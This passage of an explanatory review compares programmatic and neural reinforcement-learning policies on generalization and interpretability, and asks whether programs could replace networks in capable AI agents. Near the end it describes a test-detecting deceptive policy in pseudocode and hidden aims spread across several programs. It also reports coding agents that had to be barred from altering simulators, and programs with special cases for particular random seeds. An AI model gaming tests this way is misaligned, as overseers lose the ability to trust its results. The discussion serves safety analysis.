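V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, and d is its distance from the centre line, which is 1 at the edge. The original reward has β = 1 and the cautious one has β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight down the track, the formula reduces to V · (β − |d|). Driving faster then increases the reward anywhere on the track when β = 1, but only in the inner half when β = 0.5, and nearer the edge it reduces the reward. On the centre line, driving faster increases the cautious reward only if the car is within 27 degrees of the track's direction, compared with 45 degrees for the original. The network therefore has to slow down wherever it can't keep the car centred and straight.

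| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 | 76% of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 | 69% of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 | all 4 |

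Most of the networks that learned to drive their training track could also drive the others. The four networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three harder tracks, so they didn't need to drive as slowly as the program to transfer.

However, 17 of the 30 networks never learned CG-Speedway-1, and 11 of the 15 never learned Aalborg. A single cautious network would have had roughly a 30% chance of transferring to a given track. The perfect result for Aalborg also comes from only four networks. If the true transfer rate were 50%, all four would still transfer one time in 16.

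The experiment also lacks a control, because Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for the original reward from the 2018 paper instead of retraining the networks with their own code and settings. Those results come from only three networks. The PROPEL tests partly make up for this, since most of the 25 networks trained on Aalborg in those tests also crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would also stop generalizing if they found faster programs. PROPEL generalizes less well than the controller it starts from, which supports this conjecture. One could test it directly by running NDPS with a cautious network as its oracle, or by finding a program that drives as fast as the original network.

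### A network with 80 possible inputs

In Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the network's input to only the four yes-or-no perceptions available to a program, plus the robot's last action. On a staircase, for example, the perceptions can be identical whether the robot is going up or down, but its last action can show the direction.

The four binary perceptions and five possible last actions make 16 × 5 = 80 different inputs, however large the grid is, so the whole policy could be written as a table with 80 rows. A robot on a 100 × 100 grid mostly receives inputs that it has already received on a small one, so its inputs are hardly out of distribution. A network that receives the whole grid, by contrast, has almost certainly never received the same input before.

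With 32 units in its hidden layer, this network had an average score of 1.00 over 30 seeds on StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorners, on both the small and the large grids. It matched LEAPS on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the others.

On Harvester, the network scored 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one, but it may be doing the same thing on both. A robot that only circles the walls would score about 0.56 on the small grid, where 20 of the 36 cells inside the walls (6 × 6) lie along the edge. It would score about 0.04 on the large grid, where 388 of the 9,604 cells (98 × 98) do. These scores are close to the network's, so the network's lower score on the large grid may not be a failure to transfer.

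No policy could have scored 1.00 on the large Harvester grid, because the test allowed 10,000 steps and collecting every marker takes about 19,000, with a pick-up and a move for each cell. The highest possible score was about 0.52. Harvester may also need more memory than one past action provides, whereas hill climbing has found Karel programs that solve it on small grids.

The narrower inputs may not have made the difference. The LSTM had the same perceptions and still did badly, which suggests that a simple network matters too. Rajabpour and colleagues also trained on every possible placement of the robot and the goal in three of the tasks, and they tried 216 combinations of training settings, choosing the one with the best return on the small grids. They mention four other combinations that generalized fully on four of the five tasks. The older LSTM results come from the LEAPS experiments,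 so nobody has tested an LSTM with the same variety and tuning.

### Two state machines out of thirty

For the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues compared state machines with networks trained by deep Q-learning, which learns to predict the return of each action. They tested each policy from 100 starting positions in training conditions and 100 in the tighter test spaces.

| | State machines | Networks |
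|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in the test | 16% | 18% |

The two kinds of policy have about the same average success in the test. Two of the 30 state machines were perfect and none of the 15 networks were, but this difference could be due to chance. If each network also had a one-in-15 chance of being perfect, there would be about a 36% chance that none of the 15 were.

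The state machines look better when the comparison includes only policies that mastered the training task. Both state machines that mastered it solved every test start, while none of the six networks that mastered it did. If all eight policies had been equally likely to generalize, the chance that the two successes would both be state machines would have been one in 28. This is the best evidence from the re-examination that the form of the policy matters, although it rests on eight policies.

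The rerun also shows that a program that generalizes well can be very hard to find. At the rerun's success rate, five runs, the number Inala and colleagues made, would produce at least one perfect machine only about 29% of the time. Either they were lucky or the rerun trained its machines less well.

### Having a good policy and finding it

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the 2026 version of the re-examination, explains these results by arguing that generalization requires a set of possible policies that includes one that generalizes, and a search that can find it. On this view, the programs and networks in the three benchmarks could express similar policies, and the modified training helped the networks find the ones that generalize. The paper concludes that networks can match or exceed programs on all three. For parking, the 2025 figures support this only when measured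 by average success.

Rajabpour and colleagues note that an LSTM can in principle represent the parking machine's loop, so it could meet the first condition, but the networks they tested on parking were simpler, with a single hidden layer. On some tasks, a network can't represent the solution at all. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trains graph neural networks on small planning problems and aims for nearly perfect success on larger ones. Such a network passes information between neighbouring objects a fixed number of times, L, so it can't compute shortest paths longer than L, however much it is trained. A policy that always picks the most likely action can also circle forever, which the paper's tests avoid by preventing it from returning to states it has already visited.

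A neural network can learn to rely on a coincidence in its training tasks, such as a wall that always stands behind the goal, and fail when the coincidence disappears. A short program reads few inputs, so it has less opportunity to rely on such coincidences.

Networks can also learn what to ignore without a designer choosing for them. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) trained networks to attend to only part of their input and tested them on unseen levels of the Procgen video games. In most of the games, these networks significantly outperformed networks that attend to the whole input, and in the rest they did at least as well. Masking inputs without this sparse attention gave inconsistent results, apparently because a mask learned on familiar levels may hide the wrong things on new ones. If ignoring irrelevant inputs is what improves generalization, programs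 are one of several ways to do it.

### The sparse maze

Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a task on which they expect programs to have a real advantage. An ordinary Karel maze has narrow corridors, so the robot can follow the right-hand wall without remembering anything. In their SparseMaze, corridors are two cells wide and the robot can lose contact with the wall. They argue that finding the shortest path there requires a data structure such as a stack or a queue, and that such structures are hard for neural networks to learn.

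FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly improves programs, produced a breadth-first search after 21 iterations. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the robot's cell in a queue.
2. Take the first cell out of the queue. If it is the goal, return the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise, add each open neighbour that the search hasn't visited to the end of the queue, and return to step 2.

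The search looks at every cell three moves away before any cell four moves away, so the first path it finds is a shortest one. This works for a maze of any size, and the program scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids. A recurrent network trained with PPO averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

The comparison is seriously flawed because the program had far more information than the neural networks. Rajabpour and colleagues describe an agent that can sense only the cells around it, but the published program reads the map of all the walls, the robot's coordinates and the goal's position. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can "jump around" between distant cells. A program with a complete map can make these jumps in memory, and the robot then walks only the finished path. A robot without a map would have to walk back each time the search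 switched to a different branch. The test therefore doesn't follow Rajabpour and colleagues' own recommendation to give programs and networks the same observations.

The network also failed on the training mazes, so its score on the large ones is weak evidence about generalization. The program comes from a single run of FunSearch, while the network's results come from 30 seeds. Breadth-first search is also a textbook algorithm that surely appeared many times in the training data of the language model, Qwen 2.5-Coder.

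Networks that receive the whole maze can learn methods that extend to larger ones. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained recurrent networks from a set of small mazes rather than by trial and error. These networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can run for more steps on harder problems. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the large mazes when run for 20 repetitions and more than 70% when run for 25. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) fed the original maze back into the network at each repetition and solved much larger problems, using thousands of repetitions.

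*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) points out that earlier studies had varied only the size of the maze, and adds tests that change the number of loops and the kind of starting point. Loops matter for SparseMaze in particular, because a robot can walk in a circle inside any open two-by-two block of cells. Breadth-first search handles loops by keeping a list of visited cells. A fair test would give that program and a recurrent maze network the same maps, varying both size and the number of loops.

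### Newer tests of each side

More recent work has produced both networks and programs that cope with unfamiliar conditions, but it has mostly tested them separately. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) trained a single neural policy to drive many different cars in the racing game Gran Turismo. In tests with engine power and mass outside the training range, the policy completed laps in almost every setting, while an earlier neural method struggled with light, powerful cars. A network's failure on a new track in 2018 is therefore poor evidence about current networks.

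In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python controllers for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must flap through gaps between pipes. They then changed the game in eight ways without telling the language model. The three best controllers all survived the full 20,000 steps under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps.

When a controller failed, Ahmed and colleagues kept its code and refitted only its numerical constants. This restored full survival in three of five failures and helped somewhat in the other two. Refitting could not restore successful play when gravity pulled upward, because that needs a different program structure. Keeping structure and constants separate makes programs practical to adapt, since there are only a few constants to refit. A PPO network also learned to survive in the original game, but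 the comparison doesn't include its performance under the eight changes, with or without further training.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Racing would suit a controlled experiment because the tracks, the policy language and both rewards already exist. The experiment would have to vary one thing at a time:

1. Train programs and small networks from the same starting controller, and give each the same budget of laps.
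2. Run every combination of two sets of observations (all 29 sensors, or only those that the programs use) and two rewards (original and cautious). Networks should get the same recent readings as the programs.
3. Save policies throughout training, and compare programs and networks with the same lap time on the training track.
4. Report how many runs learn the training track, and separately how many of those transfer.
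5. Test on new tracks and with blocked sensors, without using either to choose the policies.

If programs still transferred more often than neural networks when both had the same speed, sensors and reward, the advantage would come from the programs' form. If the gap disappeared once lap times matched, the cause would be how hard each method had optimized for speed. If it disappeared only when both had the same sensors, the cause would be the difference in their observations.

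The experiment would need many more runs than anyone has used so far. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 75% and 95%, it would need about 50 policies per group that have learned the training track. At the success rate of the cautious networks on CG-Speedway-1, that means about 115 training runs per group.

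## How much of a programmatic policy can a person understand?

Even if programs generalize no better than neural networks, they could still be preferable because people can understand them. But understanding a program can mean several things. Someone who can read it knows what each line computes. Predicting what it will do is harder, especially over a whole run. Knowing why it works, and therefore what would happen if someone changed it, is harder still. There is some evidence that people can predict single actions from small programs, but very little about whether they can predict whole runs or explain why a program works.

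### One line of code

The DiPRL program for CartPole, quoted earlier from Hu and colleagues, shows how far apart these kinds of understanding can be:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*spin > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

Anyone with a calculator can work out a single action. Suppose the pole is upright and still, and the cart is at the centre of the track, moving right at 0.5 metres per second. The total is −0.16 − 2.1 × 0.5 = −1.21, so the program pushes right. This looks like a mistake, because the push makes the cart drift even faster. Here is what happens next under the standard CartPole physics:

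| Time | Pushes since the last row | Cart's speed to the right | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 0.50 m/s | upright |
| 0.08 s | 4 right | 1.28 m/s | leaning 2° left |
| 0.28 s | 8 left, 2 right | 0.13 m/s | leaning 9° left |

The first four pushes drive the cart right, out from under the pole, which tips to the left. To catch the pole, the cart has to accelerate left, which slows it down. A reader can learn only from the physics that the program speeds the cart up in order to brake it.

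An editor might reverse the sign of the velocity term so that the program pushes against the drift. That would tip the pole to the right, and the cart would move right to stay under it, which would make the drift worse. In a linear approximation of the physics, a small drift would grow more than fourfold every second.

The other numbers are also easy to misread. The constant −0.16 is small, but it makes the cart settle about half a metre left of centre, where 0.31 × position cancels it out. The angle has the largest weight, but it is in radians and never exceeds 0.21 during an episode, so it adds or subtracts at most 1.4. The cart's speed contributes more than that at 0.08 seconds, when it adds 2.7.

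This program is also unusually short. The CartPole programs in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had an average depth of 4.67, and each extra level adds another weighted test.

### Features designed by hand

*Scheduling That Speaks*, published in May 2026, searches for programs that schedule a job shop. This is a workshop where each job is a series of operations on different machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The program's actions are dispatching rules, simple rules that factories already use to choose which job goes next. One program, with the rules written out, is

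```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest next operation
```

The five features summarize the state of the workshop, and their definitions are in an appendix:

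| Feature | Name in the paper | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| LD | machine load balance | gap between the largest and smallest machine loads, divided by the largest |
| AM | available machine ratio | share of machines that are free |
| AO | available operation ratio | share of operations that could start now |
| JD | job remaining time balance | gap between the most and least work remaining in a job, divided by the most |
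| ST | shortest operation remaining time balance | gap between the longest and shortest unscheduled operations, divided by the longest |

The feature names are misleading. A "balance" of 0 means perfectly even and a value near 1 means very uneven, so a reader who relied on the names would get the effect of three features backwards. ST also leaves out a lot of detail. If the longest unscheduled operation takes 50 minutes and the shortest takes 10, ST is 0.8 whether there is one short operation or a hundred.

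Suppose LD and JD are both 0.5, AO is 0.2, ST is 0.8, and five of ten machines are free. The total is −0.68 in the top test and 0.05 in the `else if` test, so the program chooses the job with the fewest operations remaining. If one more machine becomes busy and nothing else changes, the `else if` total falls to −0.12, and the program switches to the job with the shortest next operation. The arithmetic is simple, but a reader can't tell from it why one more busy machine should change the rule.

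*Scheduling That Speaks* offers a reason for the large negative weight on ST. When operations vary widely in length, giving priority to the job with the most work can tie up machines with long operations. This explanation is plausible, but the search chose the weights only because they produced short schedules. The search also ran separately on each scheduling problem, so a weight may reflect a quirk of one set of jobs.

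The dispatching rules are easy to understand, but the program's advantage comes from switching between them. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules were on average 1.02% longer than the best known, compared with 8.31% for the rule of always choosing the job with the most work remaining. That improvement depends on the weights, which are the hardest part of the program to explain.

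### Features from a neural network

A program that plays a video game may refer to `ball.y` as if the ball's height were given. If the agent receives only pixels, a neural network has to find the ball first, and its mistakes don't appear in the program. Suppose a program uses the positions of three objects, and the network locates each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. About 3% of the program's decisions then use at least one wrong position, even if every line of the program is right.

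Published tests often avoid this problem. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) turned neural agents into Python programs made of nested `if` statements. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. But the object positions came from the game's memory, not from a network that detects objects on the screen. This shows that a short program can play well when it is given the correct positions. Running the same programs on positions detected from the screen would show how much perception errors affect their play.

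### Longer programs

More accurate programs are often longer. Shah and colleagues used NEAR to produce two programs for the mouse-sniffing task. The program of depth 2 had an F1 score of 0.22, and the one of depth 8 scored 0.46, close to the neural network's 0.48. The shorter program averages a function of the mice's positions over ten frames. Shah and colleagues interpret it as predicting a sniff when one mouse is near the right side of the cage and both are near the bottom. A reader can easily understand this rule and see that it relies on where sniffing tends to happen rather than what it looks like.

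The longer program combines position, speed and distance, and switches between them with an `if` statement. Shah and colleagues call it more difficult to interpret, but they didn't test either program on readers. The printed versions leave out the numerical weights, so a reader can't calculate any predictions from them.

Length affects some tasks more than others. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that policies for Lunar Lander could become simpler, up to a point, without losing reward. They also distinguish between working out one action and reading the whole policy, and the two can favour different policies. For example, Lunar Lander has eight sensor readings and four actions:

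| | Decision tree with 64 endpoints | Network with two hidden layers of 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| To work out one action | 6 comparisons, if the tree is balanced | 64 multiplications, plus additions |
| To read everything | 63 tests and 64 actions | 76 numbers |

A single decision is much easier to follow in the tree, but the network is shorter to read in full. Neither count measures how hard it is to understand why the policy works.

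### Scoring programs without readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis found in 2023 that papers on programmatic policies usually present a few programs and claim that they are interpretable. They also point out that a neural network is itself a program, in a language of layers and nodes, so being a program guarantees nothing. Their paper, *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposes a test with three copies of a language model, GPT-4 in their experiments:

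1. One copy reads a program and explains it in plain English, without programming terms or a line-by-line account.
2. Another checks the explanation for programming terms, and requests a new one if it finds any.
3. A third tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.

The score measures how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave. Bashir and colleagues tested this on MicroRTS programs, then made the programs harder to read by adding lines that do nothing. The table shows how often the original and rebuilt programs chose the same action:

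| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

For comparison, a program picked at random from the same search agreed with the original 73.3% of the time. With 23 useless lines, the explanation helped no more than a random pick, at least by this measure. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the intended reader, and they still regard studies with people as the best evidence.

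The score also mainly measures whether the code can be read. One published explanation lists the units to train and their numbers, such as two workers and eight heavy units, in almost the same order as the code. That is enough to rebuild the program without knowing why the strategy wins.

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 method measures interpretability without a language model. They rewrite each policy as plain Python without loops or array operations, then measure how long the program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. Decision trees were faster than networks, but networks could be smaller, as in the Lunar Lander example. These measures are quick enough to apply to thousands of policies. However, the CartPole program would do extremely well on both, even though its velocity term would puzzle most readers. Removing loops also penalizes some of the most readable programs.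 For example, the four-line Karel solution to TopOff would get longer with every extra cell in the row.

### What happens when people read them?

In the largest available study, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online received an agent's policy as a decision tree, a program or a text. They predicted the agent's actions most accurately from the tree but preferred to use text. They rated the program harder to use than the tree or either of two versions of the text. People with little experience of computer science made better predictions from one of the texts than from the tree or the program. The way a policy is presented therefore affects how well people understand it, and their preferences are a poor guide to their understanding.

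Other studies test a narrower skill. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people read logical rules describing a robot's policy and chose between its actual steering command and one in the opposite direction. They did better than chance but only had to get the direction right, and the paper calls the study minimal. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people infer a decision tree's actions in the game Ms. Pac-Man over four trials and then rate their trust in it. The study includes only one policy, so it can't show whether the tree is easier to understand than other policies.

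The questions in all three studies are about individual decisions. A person could answer every such question about the CartPole program correctly and still make the disastrous edit to its velocity term.

Many papers have no evidence that people can understand their programs. Hu and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work, and so does *Scheduling That Speaks*, which had ChatGPT explain its program instead. Shah and colleagues use a program's structural cost as a stand-in for interpretability, and Saulières's survey uses a policy's form. These papers show that their programs are short or have a familiar form, but people may still not understand them.

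### Editing and checking without full understanding

One reply is that people can check and edit a program even if they don't fully understand it. For example, if all four readings in the CartPole program are zero or positive, every term in the condition is zero or negative, so the total is at most −0.16 and the program always pushes right. This short proof covers infinitely many situations. Proving something similar about a neural network takes specialized software, and Kohler and colleagues found in 2025 that the time required rises steeply with the network's size.

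But this proof covers only one decision at a time. Proving that the pole stays up would also require a model of the physics. Kohler and colleagues also say that finding a set of checks that covers every risk is an open problem. Despite its name, the "policy verification" in *Scheduling That Speaks* is a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions, which can reveal patterns but can't prove how the policy behaves in other situations.

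Kohler and colleagues (2024) report that people could edit the Atari programs to correct agents that had learned the wrong goal. An editor with a simulator can test each change, so a bad edit to the CartPole program would show up within seconds. On a physical machine, a failed test may cause damage, so the editor needs to understand much better why the program works. Hu and colleagues warn that readable syntax can lead people to trust a policy whose behaviour nobody has validated.

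The consequences of a bad edit also depend on the program's actions. Changing a weight in the scheduling program can make the work finish later, but the program still chooses among established dispatching rules, so it produces a workable schedule. In the CartPole program, however, each action is a single push, and a few wrong pushes can make the pole fall.

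## Could synthesized programs replace neural networks in highly capable agents?

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to run on code that people can inspect instead of on neural networks. Researchers have extracted exact programs from very small networks, and coding agents now write programs that rival standard reinforcement learning on many control tasks. But nobody has turned a large general-purpose network into a readable program, and the coding agents are built on such networks. Programs are more likely to succeed as parts of a capable agent, or as checks on one, than to replace its network.

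### Hidden aims and competitiveness

The safety argument begins with the limits of testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that tests can hardly rule out a system that recognizes the test environment and behaves well only there. Written as a program, such a policy might look like this:

```
if looks_like_a_test(observation):
    return what_testers_want(observation)
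else:
    return what_serves_my_goal(observation)
```

A reviewer would notice these lines at once, whereas a network could spread the same behaviour over millions of weights. Real code need not use such revealing names, so hiding an aim in a program is harder than in a network but still possible.

A safer method helps only if people use it, so Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judges proposals by competitiveness as well as safety. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. NDPS was at a disadvantage on both measures, because its programs drove more slowly than the network and finding them took a long search after the network's training.

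If a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and turning its network into a program would take eight months, it has a strong reason to skip the conversion. If it converts the network anyway, a rival's unconverted network may reach users first. Hubinger notes that doing nothing is safe, in that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't change what would have happened anyway. A safe method that nobody adopts has the same drawback. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts a proposal as a failure if other AI systems would easily outcompete the result.

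How much performance matters depends on the job. In microscope AI, one of the proposals Hubinger assesses, people study a trained network to learn what it has discovered, then make the decisions themselves. This approach might be good enough for a few important decisions, but not for controlling a robot's fingers.

### The case for turning networks into code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. Gradients guide their training, while a direct search through Python programs has no gradients to follow. Once trained, a network is only one of many ways to carry out a computation. "The black box helps for learning, not for execution," they write, and they expect no loss of performance if conventional software carries out the same computation.

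Tegmark and Omohundro propose letting AI discover an algorithm, then expressing it as code with a formal proof that it meets a written specification. A language model could write the code directly, or another AI could work out the algorithm from the trained network's weights, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might need to be at least as intelligent as a person, and by then it could be too late to make it safe.

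Their argument shows that a program could match a network's performance, but not that anyone could read the program. A Python program that copied every weight would perform just as well as the network and be no easier to understand. The plan depends on finding a much simpler program that does the same thing.

### Programs extracted from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the interpretability route on recurrent networks. These read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as memory. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

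1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that does the task with perfect accuracy.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler, equivalent form, and round any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and work out which bits or whole numbers each cluster represents.
4. Find a short formula for each update of the memory, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

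In step 3, for instance, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted program was the addition method taught in school, applied to binary digits.

MIPS solved 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks, which involved lists of bits or whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but failed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already removed any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's score measures only how often it can extract a program from a network that has learned the task.

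Small changes to a task could defeat the method:

| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| adding numbers in base 2 | adding numbers in bases 3 to 7 |
| running total modulo 3 | running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones | the same for the last four bits |
| size of the difference between two numbers | difference between the sizes of two numbers |

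Some failures came from noise in the hidden states, which put a few wrong entries in the table that the formulas had to fit. In others, the network stored information as continuous values instead of distinct states. The method also scales poorly. To decode b bits, MIPS tries every way of matching 2^b clusters to strings of bits, which means 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

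Even a correct extraction can be baffling. Here are two programs from the same experiment, condensed, that both add up the last five numbers in a list. On each line, all five variables change at once:

```
# starts from 198, -11, -3, 483, 0
a, b, c, d, e = c-b+190, b-c-d-e+x+480, b-e+8, e-b-x+472, a+b-e-187
output = 483 - d

# starts from 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
output = a + b + c + d + e
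```

MIPS produced the readable version only when it simplified the weights in step 2. Without that step, the result was still short and exact, but few readers could tell what it did.

More recent work extracts programs from transformers, the type of network used in language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers programs for tasks such as copying a string and sorting a list. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to mirror a transformer's operations. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a specially built "Discrete Transformer". Both methods are still far from extracting a program from a network trained on much of the internet.

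A network is also easier to decode if its maker had a simple strategy in mind. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the weights of networks that play the Atari game Breakout, without training them. The two networks that played well used only 4% and 6% of their weights. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated one of them into Python without running it, and the translation matched the network in every game state. A network trained on Breakout with PPO used nearly all its weights, most of them tiny, so the translation is weak evidence of how readable a trained network would be.

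### Policies written by coding agents

The other route in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, having a language model write the code, has advanced faster. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had Codex write policies for 57 Atari games. Codex played each game, studied the logs and videos, and edited its code, without training a neural network. Weng calls this heuristic learning.

In Breakout, an early program returned the ball reliably but got stuck at 387 points, with the ball repeating a path that hit no bricks. Codex changed the program to aim slightly off target after a long time without reward, which raised the score to 507. Further fixes for fast, low balls and for the last few bricks raised the score to 864, the maximum.

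The programs' median score across all the games was 0.83, where 1 is the human baseline. Two implementations of PPO scored 0.80 and 0.98. The 0.83 uses whichever input worked better in each game, the screen or the console's memory. With the screen alone, the programs' median was 0.81 after about 9.7 million steps, slightly below the 0.88 and 0.92 that PPO reached after 10 million. The comparison also leaves out the computation Codex used to read, write and watch videos.

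Weng's program for a walking robot scored about 3,200 with a rhythmic gait. It reached about 6,000, in the usual range for neural policies, after Codex added a planner that tests dozens of short action sequences in a physics simulator before every step. The description "competitive with PPO" therefore needs qualifying, because the final program requires a model of the robot's body while it runs and an ordinary PPO policy does not.

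Ahmed and colleagues avoid planning. For robots, a language model writes formulas that describe the robot's posture and movement, and a numerical search sets how strongly each formula affects each motor. For Atari games, the model writes the whole program and revises it after every episode. After one revision, the Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's predicted position instead of its current one, and the score rose from −8 to +18.

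These programs beat PPO on three of six Atari games and lost on the other three, although PPO had 20 million steps and most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000. However, each program's score is from its best single episode in a run, and the programs received a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen image. The programs were not compared with PPO on the robot tasks. On HalfCheetah, the program scored 3,959, far below the 14,627 of Qiu and Zhu's neural oracle, though the two experiments may have used different versions of the task.

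In the most carefully matched comparison, *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) gave coding agents and neural policies the same observations, actions and number of simulator steps on 13 fluid-control tasks. The best programs beat the best neural policy on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. The language model cost about $12 per task with Codex. Programs can now compete with neural networks on narrow control problems in both performance and training requirements, provided that the language model has already been trained.

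### What might not fit in a program

These tasks have compact solutions, but much of what a capable agent knows may have no compact form. Weng, who is enthusiastic about programs, cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a large photo-recognition benchmark, in pure Python without a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues, who support guaranteed safety, doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. An agent that negotiates, teaches or manages people would need to predict human behaviour well, so their concession is a strong reason to doubt that programs could fully replace neural networks.

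The programs have also been tested on small or well-prepared inputs. Gumin and colleagues note that most earlier tests of programmatic policies used grid worlds, and newer tests often supply object positions. More information can make the search harder. In one of Garnier and colleagues' tasks, the policy controls jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. The program scored −0.12 with the original, limited set of sensors and −0.33 with measurements from the whole flow, while the best neural policy scored about 0 with the original sensors.

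A program could grow to cover more situations, but people may no longer understand it. Weng warns that a system that only adds rules becomes a "big ball of mud" that nobody dares to change. The difficulty depends mostly on how many parts of the program affect one another. If every line can affect every other, an 80-line program has 3,160 pairs of lines to consider, and a 10,000-line program has about 50 million.

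Finally, a readable program can pursue the wrong goal. Ahmed and colleagues' program for a simulated humanoid earned a return of 473, but the robot ended about 0.44 metres behind its starting point. It had collected 512 points for staying upright and lost some elsewhere. The reward gave points for standing still, and someone who read the program without also checking the reward would not find that mistake.

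### Is the capability in the program or in its writer?

A finished program can do its fixed task without help from a neural network. Ahmed and colleagues' Pong program picks an action in 11 millionths of a second, while a language model playing the game directly takes 1.3 seconds.

The ability to solve new tasks remains in the language model, so a system that writes a new program for each problem is only as general as that model. Garnier and colleagues gave four coding agents the same instructions and budgets on seven tasks. Their average normalized scores were 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

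People can oversee a program by reading it, testing it in unfamiliar conditions and comparing its behaviour with what they wanted, but to oversee the program's writer they have to watch how it gets its results. Garnier and colleagues had to forbid the agents from altering the simulator, reading its hidden variables or copying it to look ahead, and they discarded programs that broke these rules. In Weng's experiments with a first-person shooter, early programs used the game's map and contained special cases for particular random seeds, which had to be removed.

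Inspecting programs one by one may also miss an aim that the writer pursues across many of them. One program might collect passwords for a legitimate purpose and another might send routine backups to an outside server, and only the combination would be dangerous. If the writer keeps revising its programs, as in heuristic learning, each revision also needs a new inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both the code and its proof, but not the software that checks the proof. The same precaution makes sense for tests, because a writer that controls its own tests can make a bad program pass.

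### Replacing the whole agent

In today's most capable agents, a neural network makes the decisions, a role the replacement proposal would give to a program. In Codex and Claude Code, a large language model chooses the next action, and ordinary software runs its commands, returns the results and stores its files.

To replace the neural network in a highly capable agent, a program would have to handle language, perception and general knowledge as well as control. Methods that extract programs from trained networks have worked on tasks such as addition and sorting, and coding agents have written controllers for tasks with a clear score. Neither approach has produced anything close to a program that could do the coding agent's own job. If a program could do that job only by becoming as large and tangled as the network, replacing the network entirely would bring little safety benefit.

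### Replacing one component

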